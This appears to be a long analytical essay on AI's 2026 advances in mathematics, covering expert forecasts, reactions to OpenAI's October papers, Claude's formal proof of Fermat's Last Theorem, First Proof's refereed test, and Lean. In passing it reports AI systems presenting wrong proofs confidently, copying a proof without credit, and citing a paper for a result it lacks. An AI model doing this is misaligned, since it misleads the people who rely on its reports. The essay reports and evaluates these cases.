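Gowers's main evidence from the solutions themselves was weaker than his argument. He noted that experts were often amazed at first, but decided on closer inspection that a suitable person with the right small hint could have found the solution quite easily. Experts would say this if the models succeed by trying many unoriginal ideas, but also if the solutions were original and looked easy in hindsight, so their reaction does little to decide between the two explanations.

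All the counterexamples may also have a simpler explanation that requires nothing special about machines. Bloom thought that most of the human effort on the unit distance problem had gone into proving the conjecture. If that is typical, mathematicians have searched thoroughly for proofs of famous conjectures and much less for counterexamples, so a newcomer who searches equally for both will find more counterexamples.

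Gowers acknowledged in the essay that he might seem to be "desperately clinging to the hope" that people would go on contributing to mathematics. He did hope so, but he did not claim that anything would always be beyond models, and he thought they would probably clear this hurdle quite soon. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* criticised other coverage for nonetheless portraying him simply as a sceptic.

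Gowers also said he would be confident that AI had cleared the hurdle if it produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution to the cap-set problem. The problem is to find how many points one can choose in a many-dimensional grid, with three positions in each direction, without any three lying in a line. The new bounds were far better than the old ones, the method was unlike anything Gowers had considered, and a flurry of further work followed.

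### The bet from May

In his May reflection, Gowers expected no plateau and thought AI would soon solve many problems in ways that people would find "hard to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight".

There was plainly no plateau, but some of the later results are easier to explain away than others. A determined sceptic could still treat the Navier–Stokes solution and the exotic four-dimensional sphere as constructions that people had missed, like the unit distance disproof. That explanation doesn't work for the Riemann hypothesis, because no single example could have proved it.

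People had also agreed that the problem was hard long before a machine solved it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that it was reasonable to ask whether AI's earlier results came from solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other challenge, so nobody chose it because AI had solved it. Even De Toffoli and Duede, who call the proof an empty triumph, complain that people can't understand it, not that it was easy.

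So Gowers has won the bet at least for the most famous problem, though Levent Alpöge guided Claude to the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". But Gowers had predicted "many" such problems, and most of the hundreds that OpenAI's model solved in October have not had the scrutiny that nine experts gave this one.

Gowers cannot yet apply the cap-set test. He would have to know what the new method is and whether it surprises him, and by late November nobody had read the Riemann proof through. Buzzard, whom McBurnett also quotes, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Nobody can yet write the list of hints for the proof either, so nobody knows whether the list would be short.

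## Whether experts' forecasts have erred in one direction

Experts have repeatedly found AI better at mathematics than they expected. The unit distance disproof surprised both Bloom and Gowers, and Jacob Tsimerman thinks his colleagues make the same mistake every time. A run of surprises in one direction may mean that experts failed to raise their forecasts when they should have, but it can also happen to forecasters who made no mistake.

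### Why good forecasters can't predict their own revisions

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Suppose a mathematician gives AI a 30% chance of proving some conjecture by 2030, but is sure they will raise this to 50% by next year. They should say 50% now, because whatever makes them sure is already evidence. The possible rises and falls in their estimate, weighted by their chances, have to cancel out, as they do for a reader about to check a proof.

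If each revision to a forecast is equally likely to go up or down, and none affects the others, the chance of five upward revisions in a row is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. So someone who has raised a forecast five times and never lowered it has either been unlucky or started too low.

Real forecasts rarely meet those conditions, because forecasts about different problems all depend on how fast AI is improving. Suppose five mathematicians each forecast a different milestone, and all of them will have to raise their forecasts if progress is fast and lower them if it is slow. If fast and slow progress are equally likely, all five forecasts will go up half the time, compared with 3% of the time if they were independent, so the five surprises should count as one. This is a weaker excuse for one person who has been surprised by fast progress several times over several years. After the first surprise,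 that person should have raised their expectations enough that the next surprise was equally likely to go in either direction.

A calibrated forecaster's revisions also don't have to be up as often as down, since only their probability-weighted average has to be zero. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will prove a conjecture within ten years, with the same 6.7% risk in every year that begins without a proof. If the first year passes without a proof, the forecast for the remaining nine years falls to 46.4%. If a proof arrives, the forecast jumps to 100%. The forecast therefore has a 93.3% chance of falling 3.6 points and a 6.7% chance of rising 50 points, which average to zero. There is a 71% chance that it falls five years in a row. A calibrated forecaster of breakthroughs will make many small downward revisions that are easy to miss and a few large upward ones, so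 counting rises and falls without considering their sizes is a poor test of bias.

People also remember large errors. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner on 19 November 2026 at which somebody asked him how long it would be before an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, and suggested several more years. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more. The next morning he woke to news of the proof. The timing makes this a good story, but people rarely blog about such forecasts when they turn out to be right.

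### Dated forecasts and what happened

A fair test would collect forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. People have quoted many of the following forecasts because of how they turned out, so they illustrate the errors but don't show how common each one was.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast or assessment | Outcome | AI progress compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, AI researchers | Computers match people at chess and mathematics within ten years | Chess in 1997, mathematics mainly in the 2020s | Slower |
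| 2000 | Timothy Gowers, mathematician | Computers revolutionise research in pure mathematics during the next century | Well under way by 2026 | Consistent so far |
| 2019 | Christian Szegedy, AI researcher | A superhuman AI mathematician by 2029 | Unresolved | On course or faster |
| 2022 | AI experts in a forecasting tournament | Olympiad gold in 2030 (median) | July 2025 | Faster |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in the same tournament | Olympiad gold in 2035 (median) | July 2025 | Faster |
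| 2023 | Terence Tao, mathematician | AI a trustworthy co-author by 2026 | Broadly true | About as forecast |
| Launch of FrontierMath | People around the project | Scores stay below 5% for years | 10% to 25% within months | Faster |
| March 2025 | Daniel Litt, mathematician | Less than a 25% chance that AI matches the best papers of 2025 by 2030 | Unresolved, but Litt now expects to lose the bet | Probably faster |
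| Mid-2025 | Greg Burnham, Epoch AI | 5% chance that a language model solves Olympiad problem 3 or 6, or shows real creativity | A model solved one of the two in July | Faster |
| 2025, after the Olympiad | Daniel Litt | An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not clearly on the horizon | November 2026 | Faster |
| January 2026 | Daniel Litt | Current models are at about the level of a contest problem | Unit distance disproof in May | Out of date in four months |
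| From January 2026 | Yang-Hui He, mathematical physicist | Google DeepMind announces a Navier–Stokes solution by the end of the year | OpenAI did so in September | Right date, wrong company |
| November 2026 | General forecasters, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in 2035 | A week later | Faster |

Most of the recent errors are underestimates, but two of the more accurate forecasts came from the mathematicians Tao and Gowers. The Decoder counts Tao's forecast as correct, though it was too optimistic about how far AI could be trusted and too cautious about its ability. Litt was still complaining in early 2026 that the models were "not very honest" about their mistakes, but by the autumn they were solving open problems with hardly any help from a co-author. Gowers had predicted that a golden age in which computers did the boring parts of research would probably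 be short, which one would hardly expect if mathematicians couldn't imagine being replaced.

### Daniel Litt's wager

Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) describes Litt as generally seen as a sceptic who pushes back against hype. In March 2025 he made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of a company that builds training environments for AI. Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that he judged as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He gave 3:1 odds, risking three times as much as he could win, so the bet was good for him only if he thought AI's chance was below 25%.

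By February 2026 Litt expected to lose, which implies a probability above 50%. This change of mind is only weak evidence that he had started too low, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who starts at 25% can have up to a one-in-two chance of ever reaching 50%. If the chance were higher, their expected future forecast would be more than half of 50%, and therefore above 25%, which would contradict the starting figure.

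His other statements are stronger evidence, because they all erred in the same direction. After the Olympiad golds of 2025, he asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answered, "Obviously not." In the same statement, which Willison preserves, he listed obstacles such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, but said some or all of them might soon be overcome. When First Proof's results came in the following February, he told Scientific American, for its article *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, that the models had done better than he expected.

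Litt's January 2026 assessment was more a description of the models at the time than a forecast. On Epoch AI's podcast, he described their best performance as "about the level of a contest problem", adding that people could probably get more out of them with some work. Alberto, who writes The Algorithmic Bridge, points out that this was obsolete by May. But within about a month of saying it, Litt expected the models' successors to write some of the best papers in mathematics before 2030.

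Litt is a poor example of denial. He said in advance what would prove him wrong, put odds on it and then announced that he expected to lose. He was also repeatedly surprised in the same direction, which suggests that he underestimated the pace of progress.

The wager also comes closest to directly comparing a mathematician's forecast with a crowd's. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) is a version of it on Manifold, where people bet with play money. The AI gets $100,000 of computing per paper and no detailed guidance, the papers have to be in number theory, and Litt is the judge. In October 2025, about 190 traders put the chance at 63%. It fell to 56% in December and was back at 63% in April 2026.

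The crowd was much more confident in AI than Litt had been, but the comparison is rough. The bet and the market were worded differently, and the market's October figure came seven months after the bet, with the Olympiad golds in between. The market's forecast fell and then rose, as a calibrated forecast can, but three readings are too few to show that it was calibrated.

### Forecasters who don't prove theorems for a living

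If mathematicians underestimated AI to protect themselves, people outside mathematics should have made better forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events, and 80 experts on subjects such as AI. The AI experts' median date for an AI winning Olympiad gold was 2030, and they gave it an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025. The superforecasters' median date was 2035, and they gave it a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025.

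Superforecasters would not lose their jobs or standing if a machine won a medal. They may have followed the usually reliable rule that dramatic changes take longer than enthusiasts expect. The AI experts' forecasts were closer but still off by five years.

People who measure AI professionally also guessed too low. Before the 2025 Olympiad, Burnham wrote for Epoch AI that there was a 60% chance of a language model solving three problems, enough for a bronze or silver medal. He gave a 5% chance to a really creative solution or to any language model solving problem 3 or 6, normally the two hardest. Models solved five of the six problems, so they must have solved at least one of those two. Burnham was somewhat unlucky that the contest had few hard problems that year, but his expectation of a modest result was still wrong.

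People made a similar error about the FrontierMath benchmark. Yang-Hui He recalls that at its launch people thought it would remain too hard for machines for years, and that machines would not score above 5%. Within months, they scored 10% to 25%.

These other groups clearly made forecasting errors too. None of them answered exactly the same questions as a representative sample of mathematicians, so this record doesn't show whether mathematicians did worse than everyone else.

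### When the optimists were wrong

For most of AI's history, the embarrassing forecasts were the optimistic ones. In 1958 Newell and Simon, two founders of the field, predicted that computers would match people at mathematics, music and chess within a decade. Boston Review recounts that people periodically set similar deadlines, which also passed unmet. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov until 1997, 29 years after Newell and Simon's deadline, and progress on the other goals largely stalled until the 2010s.

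From 1958 until the early 2020s, nearly every prediction that machines would soon do mathematics was wrong. Mathematicians therefore had good reason to doubt the next prediction, whatever they felt about machines, but this was no reason to discount the many results machines had already produced by 2026.

Szegedy's forecast is harder to score. He noted that computers had surpassed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they would surpass people at proving theorems by about 2030. Others took this for a joke at the time because it extrapolated from two data points. One of them, He, now thinks the forecast was too conservative. Their objection to the method was sound, but a forecast can prove correct even if the argument for it is weak, just as one of Newell and Simon's successors might have guessed 1997 for chess by luck.

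Even a forecaster with good data and no preference about the outcome can easily underestimate a fast trend. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the best scores were indistinguishable from zero in April 2025, about 10% that October and about 90% by the following summer. Someone who drew a straight line through the first two scores in October would have expected about 25% nine months later.

Test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. Extrapolating the odds, the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, therefore often works better than extrapolating the score. Suppose the April score was 1%. The odds then rose from 1 to 99 to 1 to 9 by October, an 11-fold increase in six months. At that rate they would rise another 36-fold in nine months, which gives a score of 80%. The forecast depends heavily on the starting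 figure, and an April score of 2% would have given only 59%. But both forecasts are much closer to what happened than the straight line. Someone could have expected 25% by extrapolating the score in a straight line, without wanting AI to fail.

The same sort of error could explain why the surprises continued. A person who adds ten points to a forecast after each surprise will be surprised again if the technology improves faster every time, because they have revised their view of the models but not of how fast new ones improve.

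### What experts did after 6 October

A forecast shows only what someone expected. Denial requires rejecting evidence, so how experts responded once the evidence arrived matters more. OpenAI's release of 722 papers on 372 open problems provided a lot of evidence at once.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so by October it was hard to maintain that the models succeeded mainly by finding counterexamples. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously proved this for any bound below 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, and the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that no one had imagined proving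 the new result without also proving the hypothesis.

About 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarizing a report by The Verge, notes that by 8 October OpenAI had revised more than a dozen manuscripts and removed three because of a sign error. Anyone who had disputed those three papers was right, and it was reasonable to wait for someone to check the others.

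The blog Proofs and Prompts invited mathematicians to send in short reactions and began publishing them two days after the release. Mathematicians who were stunned had more reason to respond than those who were indifferent, and those in denial might not have wanted to express that view under their own names. The first six reactions in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) therefore can't represent the profession, but they show that people who accepted the results could still disagree about how to interpret them.

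Three of the six accepted the results with amazement:

- Tim Santens had thought of the new theorem on the zeta function as "complete science fiction".
- Roman Sauer found his own favourite technique in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems and called those solutions deeply creative. He concluded that mathematicians should not "defensively narrow" their focus to whatever they now regard as human qualities.
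- Xiaolei Wu saw almost all the major open problems in group theory on the list. Wu had expected such a day, but perhaps a year later, and had tried one of the problems many times with ChatGPT.

Two others were more concerned with what the results meant for people, and neither disputed what the model had done. Nicholas Williams agreed that mathematicians had learned many new facts, but said the goal must always be human understanding and that mathematicians also have to think of good conjectures. Henry Bradford felt disoriented and worried that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft.

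Henry Wilton came closest to withholding acceptance. He cared about more than a dozen of the problems, had not yet studied any of the proofs in detail, and expected that checking and digesting them would take months. His main complaint was that open problems are a resource the community built up over decades or centuries, and that OpenAI was damaging it for financial gain. He also complained that the company had not shared its failure rates, which was only partly fair. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had given the number of problems it tried, although that figure doesn't explain how the company chose them.

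None of the six claimed that the results were false. The best evidence of denial is second-hand. Wu noticed some people still claiming that the problems solved in their own fields "were actually not so important", and added, "But I guess I had already passed that stage." In September, Aaronson (2026) had complained in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* about people who say no one ever denied that AI could do its latest feat, when they had denied it themselves. He gave no names, so the charge is hard to check. He did apply the standard to himself, recalling that twenty years earlier he and even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when a machine solved a Millennium problem.

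Dana Moshkovitz's response to one of the October papers is evidence for the opposite view. The paper proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Moshkovitz, a computer scientist, had been working towards a proof for as long as Aaronson, her husband, had known her. Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that there was a Lean proof but that apparently no human had yet understood it. Moshkovitz started reading that night. In messages Aaronson quotes, she found the paper horribly written, with irrelevant citations and a strange recursive construction that she called "alien craziness". She used another OpenAI model to help her follow it, and still thought there might be a more natural proof.

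Moshkovitz had as strong a motive to reject the result as anybody. She criticised the writing severely, but she spent the evening working out how the proof went. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that even before the release, three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own because they had heard rumours of an AI proof. Their rush suggests they thought AI was capable of such a proof.

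Some enthusiasts overstated the results in the release. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, wrote that each of the 722 papers solved a famous open problem. OpenAI counted 372 results, more than a third of which were not full solutions. Häggström had tried and failed to solve some of the problems in the 1990s and early 2000s, so wounded pride would be expected to make him understate the results, not exaggerate them.

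### Kevin Buzzard is beaten to Fermat

In early September 2026, a month before OpenAI's release, Kevin Buzzard learned that AI had overtaken his main project. Since 2024 he had been leading an effort to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, with a five-year grant of about £1 million. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but nobody had formalised the whole proof.

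Buzzard said in *On the ingredients for Fermat* that he was not claiming his team would finish within five years. His proposal committed him only to reducing Fermat's Last Theorem to results that mathematicians already knew in the 1980s.

Claude took eleven days to finish the project described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. According to a technical note from Anthropic, people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents did build on human work, including Lean's main library and Buzzard's project. An earlier attempt failed because the agents lost track of what they were doing, and they succeeded only after the team gave them a better system for coordinating.

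The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard was at a music festival with poor reception when a stranger emailed him about a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that he dismissed the sender as a crank. An expert on the theorem would normally be right to dismiss such an email. Once Buzzard had the code, he compiled all 13 million lines and ran the standard checking tool. He also asked an AI agent to flag anything that was neither a definition nor a proof, and inspected the roughly 100 lines it found in case Claude had exploited a bug in Lean. He concluded that cheating was extremely unlikely.

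In *FLT*, a post on his blog Xena, Buzzard congratulated Anthropic on Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but wrote that it followed the early literature and "adds nothing" to the mathematics. He already thought Wiles's proof was 99.9% likely to be correct, so no formal proof, whoever wrote it, could have raised his confidence by more than a tenth of a percentage point. His remark therefore need not be sour grapes, though it sounds that way out of context. He was emphatic that Claude's work mattered for formalisation, arguing that if a machine can translate thousands of pages of mathematics in eleven days, it will soon be able to formalise new research as people produce it.

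Buzzard also acknowledged that some of his project remained. His grant also commits him to contributing basic number theory to Lean's library and writing a guide to the modern proof for human readers. The library can't accept Claude's code as it stands, partly because its volunteers can't review that much code. Both tasks were in the grant before Claude finished, so he didn't invent them to replace the one he had lost.

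The computer scientist Donald Knuth responded similarly, but more lightly, in March, after Claude solved an open problem he had spent several weeks on. He was delighted, and said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Denial or a fast trend

If the whole profession were in denial, mathematicians should have forecast worse than outsiders and resisted computer-checked results. The forecasts don't establish that mathematicians did worse. Superforecasters predicted Olympiad gold ten years too late, and Litt began well below the Manifold crowd but soon moved towards it. The reactions are mostly evidence against resistance to computer-checked results, even allowing for who chose to write in. Most of the record therefore looks like ordinary underestimation of a fast trend, which decades of missed deadlines had made more tempting.

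That explanation covers what people expected before a result, but not why someone would play down the result afterwards. Wu's acquaintances may have been doing that, or they may always have thought those problems minor. Mathematicians leave good evidence on this point, because their grant applications and paper introductions explain why a problem matters. If somebody called a conjecture central to the field in 2024 and unimportant on 7 October 2026, having learned nothing new about it except that a machine had solved it, denial would be the better explanation.

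## Blind refereeing and machine-checked proofs

A judge's opinion of AI would matter less if the judge didn't know who had written a proof, or if a program checked it without regard to its author. The organisers of First Proof, the test on unpublished research problems, tried a version of blind judging in June 2026. The people who checked the Riemann proof in November relied on a program.

### What a label does to a reader

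Experimenters measure the effect of a label by showing people the same text and changing only what they say about its author. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had GPT-4 write its own versions of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells a trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They asked 556 people and 13 AI models to judge GPT-4's versions against Queneau's. Some judges saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped labels. The preference for text labelled as human was 13.7 percentage points in people and 34.3 in the AI models. Replacing a journal's referees with language models to remove this bias might therefore increase it.

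In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested how the label affected perceived accuracy among 4,976 people in Britain and the United States. The label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written them. Labelling a headline false had about three times the effect. People seemed to assume that "AI-generated" meant no human had supervised the work. Other labelling experiments, with short fiction and relationship advice, found no such effect on average, so the effect depends on what people are reading and what they think the label means.

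None of these readers was refereeing a proof, but the two kinds of judgement have counterparts in mathematics. Someone who can't check a headline may reasonably treat the label as evidence about whether it is true, and a mathematician who has read only an announcement is in much the same position. Someone comparing two passages has everything they need in front of them, so it is harder to defend changing their opinion of the prose because of a label. A referee judging whether a proof is elegant or deep is more like the second reader. To judge correctness, the referee can go back to the proof and look for a step that fails.

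### Can anyone tell?

Mohan Ganesalingam and Timothy Gowers ran an informal test with proofs in 2013, using a program they had written to solve simple exercises about metric spaces (sets with a notion of distance) and write up the solutions in ordinary mathematical English. Gowers posted five problems on his blog, each with three write-ups, one by the program, one by an undergraduate and one by a doctoral student. Readers first commented without knowing that a program had taken part. He then told them and asked them to vote on which write-ups were the program's. About half of the voters chose correctly, compared with the third expected from guessing, and some were certain that a student's write-up was the computer's.

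Readers could tell to some extent who had written a proof, but not reliably. The test didn't measure whether people marked a proof down once they knew its author. The exercises were also routine, which left writers few choices that could identify them.

Modern models leave more traces in their proofs. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models reprove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, citing only what came earlier in the book. They compared each proof's citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation, dividing the number of citations two proofs share by the number that appear in either. Independent runs of the same model scored about 0.68 against each other but only 0.37 against Heath. About 40% of the AI citations went to definitions, postulates and other foundations, compared with 13% of Heath's.

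Some of that difference may come from Euclid, whose text is the only human one in the comparison and leaves many obvious steps unstated. A second human author might also have differed from it considerably. Li and colleagues also didn't examine whether a reader could recognize the machine-written text. But if research proofs show similar habits, removing the name won't hide an AI author from an expert who has read a few dozen AI proofs.

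### First Proof's first batch

First Proof began in February as an experiment without formal grading. Eleven mathematicians published ten lemmas from their own unpublished work, each with a known proof of at most five pages, and gave everyone a week to prove them. They did not enforce rules on human help, and the answers went to an online discussion board.

The organisers also tried the problems on AI models. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models produced a confident proof of every problem, but only two of the proofs were correct, and a nearly identical proof of one of those two problems already existed. Martin Hairer had posted a sketch of a proof for another problem, which he wrote, on his website, but the models failed to fill in the gaps. OpenAI's unreleased models worked for the week with feedback from human experts,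 and the company thought six of its ten solutions had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. Most of the outside submissions looked like very convincing nonsense.

Scientific American opened its report by saying that AI was not about to replace mathematicians, and a few sentences later said it was too soon to know how many problems AI had solved. The organisers' early count was two out of ten. Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, puts the later count at six or more for all the models together. Both scores are fair, but the first covers particular models that the organisers tested, and the second pools everybody's best efforts, some with human help. People who looked at the same early results also reacted differently. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge student who had used AI to solve an Erdős problem,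 was somewhat disappointed, while Scott Armstrong of Sorbonne University had colleagues who were in shock. Daniel Litt had expected two or three clear successes from public models, which is about what the organisers found.

### Ten problems, four systems and thirty referees

For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves, paid referees and kept a record of everything. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in enough detail for others to repeat it. The contributors supplied problems from ten fields, with proofs of up to eight pages that had never been online. They also wrote down in advance how new and how hard they thought each solution was, so that hindsight could not influence those opinions.

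Each system got all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to solve them without human help. Three of the systems were "harnesses", programs that call public models repeatedly and have them check or improve the answers.

- System A came from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. It used mainly ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and could also consult models from Google and Anthropic.
- System B came from the University of California, Los Angeles, where Terence Tao was one of the team's leaders. It was also built on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.
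- System C was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt.
- System D came from Princeton and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its team reported technical faults that had corrupted part of the run.

Thirty experts met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June, and two or three of them reviewed each solution. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A gap in a proof counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent specialist to repair it without anyone reviewing the repair. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded lower than minor revisions, however bad its exposition or citations. The editors then settled on one verdict for each solution, which passed if it was judged essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

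| Problem | Human effort, by the contributors' account | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Several days | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | About four years, off and on, for the original version | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Not given | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | A third of two weeks | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
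| 5. Random differential equations | Four to five weeks | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | Four to five months | No output | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Three to four hours | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Not given | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Not given | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
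| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Two to three weeks for a strong graduate student | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| **Passes** | | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| **Computing cost** | | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | $1,014 |

Seven problems received at least one pass, but no system passed more than six. System A might have passed a seventh. Errors on OpenAI's end were the only reason it didn't answer Problem 6, and the plain ChatGPT model inside it solved that problem on its own. Of the 39 solutions, referees passed 17 and rejected 19 outright.

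The time people had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether the AI systems could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had put months of work into the project behind Problem 6, and System C solved the problem for $11. Larry Guth's Problem 4 took him the equivalent of a few days, but no system solved it, including one that spent $951 on it. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature.

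The systems' worst faults also involved the literature. Richard Schwartz had adapted Problem 2 from a theorem he had recently published, and wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems passed, but all three followed his proof for the hard half, in places line by line and with the same letters as labels, and two did not cite him. System C's answer to Problem 4 quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved, and attributed it to a paper by Guth that does not contain it.

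But the referees also found new mathematics. System A's answer to Problem 5 differed from the human proof and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result, and all three reviewers gave it the top grade. Its pass on Problem 3 shows how much judgement a grade can involve. The question asked for which values of a probability a certain inequality always holds. Nobody knows the full answer, and the human solution covered only probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁶. System A missed the idea behind that solution but proved the inequality for a different family of values, and the referees passed it.

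### What the referees could not see

The organisers replaced the systems' names with random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and Abouzaid and colleagues describe the refereeing as double blind. The referees did not know which system had written each solution, but they knew that all of the solutions came from AI. One complained that "the AI system" should have cited a known paper, and another said one solution came closest to resembling the work of "an actual mathematician". The organisers did not mix in any human proofs. A single expert had refereed each contributor's own solution separately, before the test.

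The grades therefore compare the four systems fairly, because a referee who disliked OpenAI couldn't single out its entry and mark it down. But the grades can't show whether referees were harsher on AI proofs than they would have been on the same proofs by people.

If the referees did apply a different standard, it may have been more lenient in some respects. The editors remarked that a journal would probably have immediately rejected a human author for uncredited borrowing like System A's on Problem 2. Here, the rule about correct proofs guaranteed the solution a pass. One of the reviewers on that problem was evidently Schwartz himself, who found it "pretty shocking" that System B's bibliography left out his paper. He had strong reason to be hostile, but System B's solution passed too. Clear grade definitions can limit the effect of a referee's feelings even when the refereeing isn't blind.

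Knowing that a machine wrote a proof can also improve refereeing. The referees noticed that AI solutions often explained routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hardest one, sometimes citing a paper that didn't contain the result. A referee who knows about this pattern will look up the citations at the difficult step, but might let them pass if they thought a respected colleague wrote the proof. Hiding the author is therefore best for measuring bias, but it may be worse for catching mistakes.

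To measure the bias, organisers would have to mix human and AI proofs of the same problems and tell referees, at random, that each was by a person or a machine. Suppose that about half of the proofs pass and that an AI label lowers the pass rate by 13.7 points, as much as it did for literary taste. The organisers would need a little over 200 independent verdicts under each label to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The second batch of First Proof produced between 78 and 117 verdicts in total. Someone would also have to rewrite the proofs in a common style so that the prose didn't reveal the author, but referees then couldn't judge the original exposition.

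### One set of scores, several headlines

Nature reported the June results under the headline *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), but no human took the test. The contributors chose problems they had already solved, so people as a group were certain to score ten out of ten. Each contributor had also worked in their own speciality, often for weeks and sometimes with collaborators. A fairer comparison would give one mathematician all ten problems and 24 hours, and it's hard to think of anybody who would pass six.

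Another report, Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gave the best system six or seven out of ten, because some answers were close to the boundary between grades. First Proof's organisers had tried to avoid questions that AI would find easy, so the questions were not the fair sample of a syllabus that a school grade suggests. In April they tested the candidate problems on several strong models, with a limit of 30 minutes, and discarded two after the models reduced one to a published result and found a paper that nearly answered the other. The models solved none of the remaining ten. Easier problems would have given a higher score, so six out of ten does not estimate the share of research lemmas that AI can prove.

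Harvard's own account, by Moskowitz, had the subheading "Humans still doing the heavy lifting". A reporter could just as accurately have written that public models had gone from two correct answers in the organisers' own February tests to five from a single prompt in June. That comparison also has problems, since the questions were different and the proofs were allowed to be longer. These headlines all describe roughly the same performance, but their writers chose different things to compare it with (a specialist, a perfect score, the models of four months earlier). A reader who sees only the headline may mistake that choice for a finding.

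### What Lean checks

Refereeing took 30 people two days for 39 short solutions, and Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived of First Proof with Rachel Ward, thought one of the main findings was how hard the checking was. A formal proof transfers most of that work to a computer. The process has several steps:

1. Someone writes the theorem's statement in Lean.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof. Lean's tools expand it into a complete version in which every step is explicit.
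3. The kernel, Lean's small trusted program, goes through the complete version. Lean treats a proof of "if P, then Q" as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Checking a proof therefore largely means checking that every function receives the kind of input it requires.
4. Lean lists the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that the theorem depends on.
5. For an important result, people export the complete proof to a file and run other checking programs on it, which different programmers have written.

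A mistake in the second step does no harm, because the kernel rejects invalid proof steps. The kernel has no information about who or what wrote the code, so its verdict on the code is blind, unlike the verdicts in First Proof.

People still have to check that Lean has verified the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on Kevin Buzzard's blog, illustrates this with a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but nobody could prove it. Slips that make a theorem too easy are more dangerous. If somebody accidentally restricted a theorem to numbers both greater than 5 and less than 3, Lean would accept a one-line proof, because there are no such numbers.

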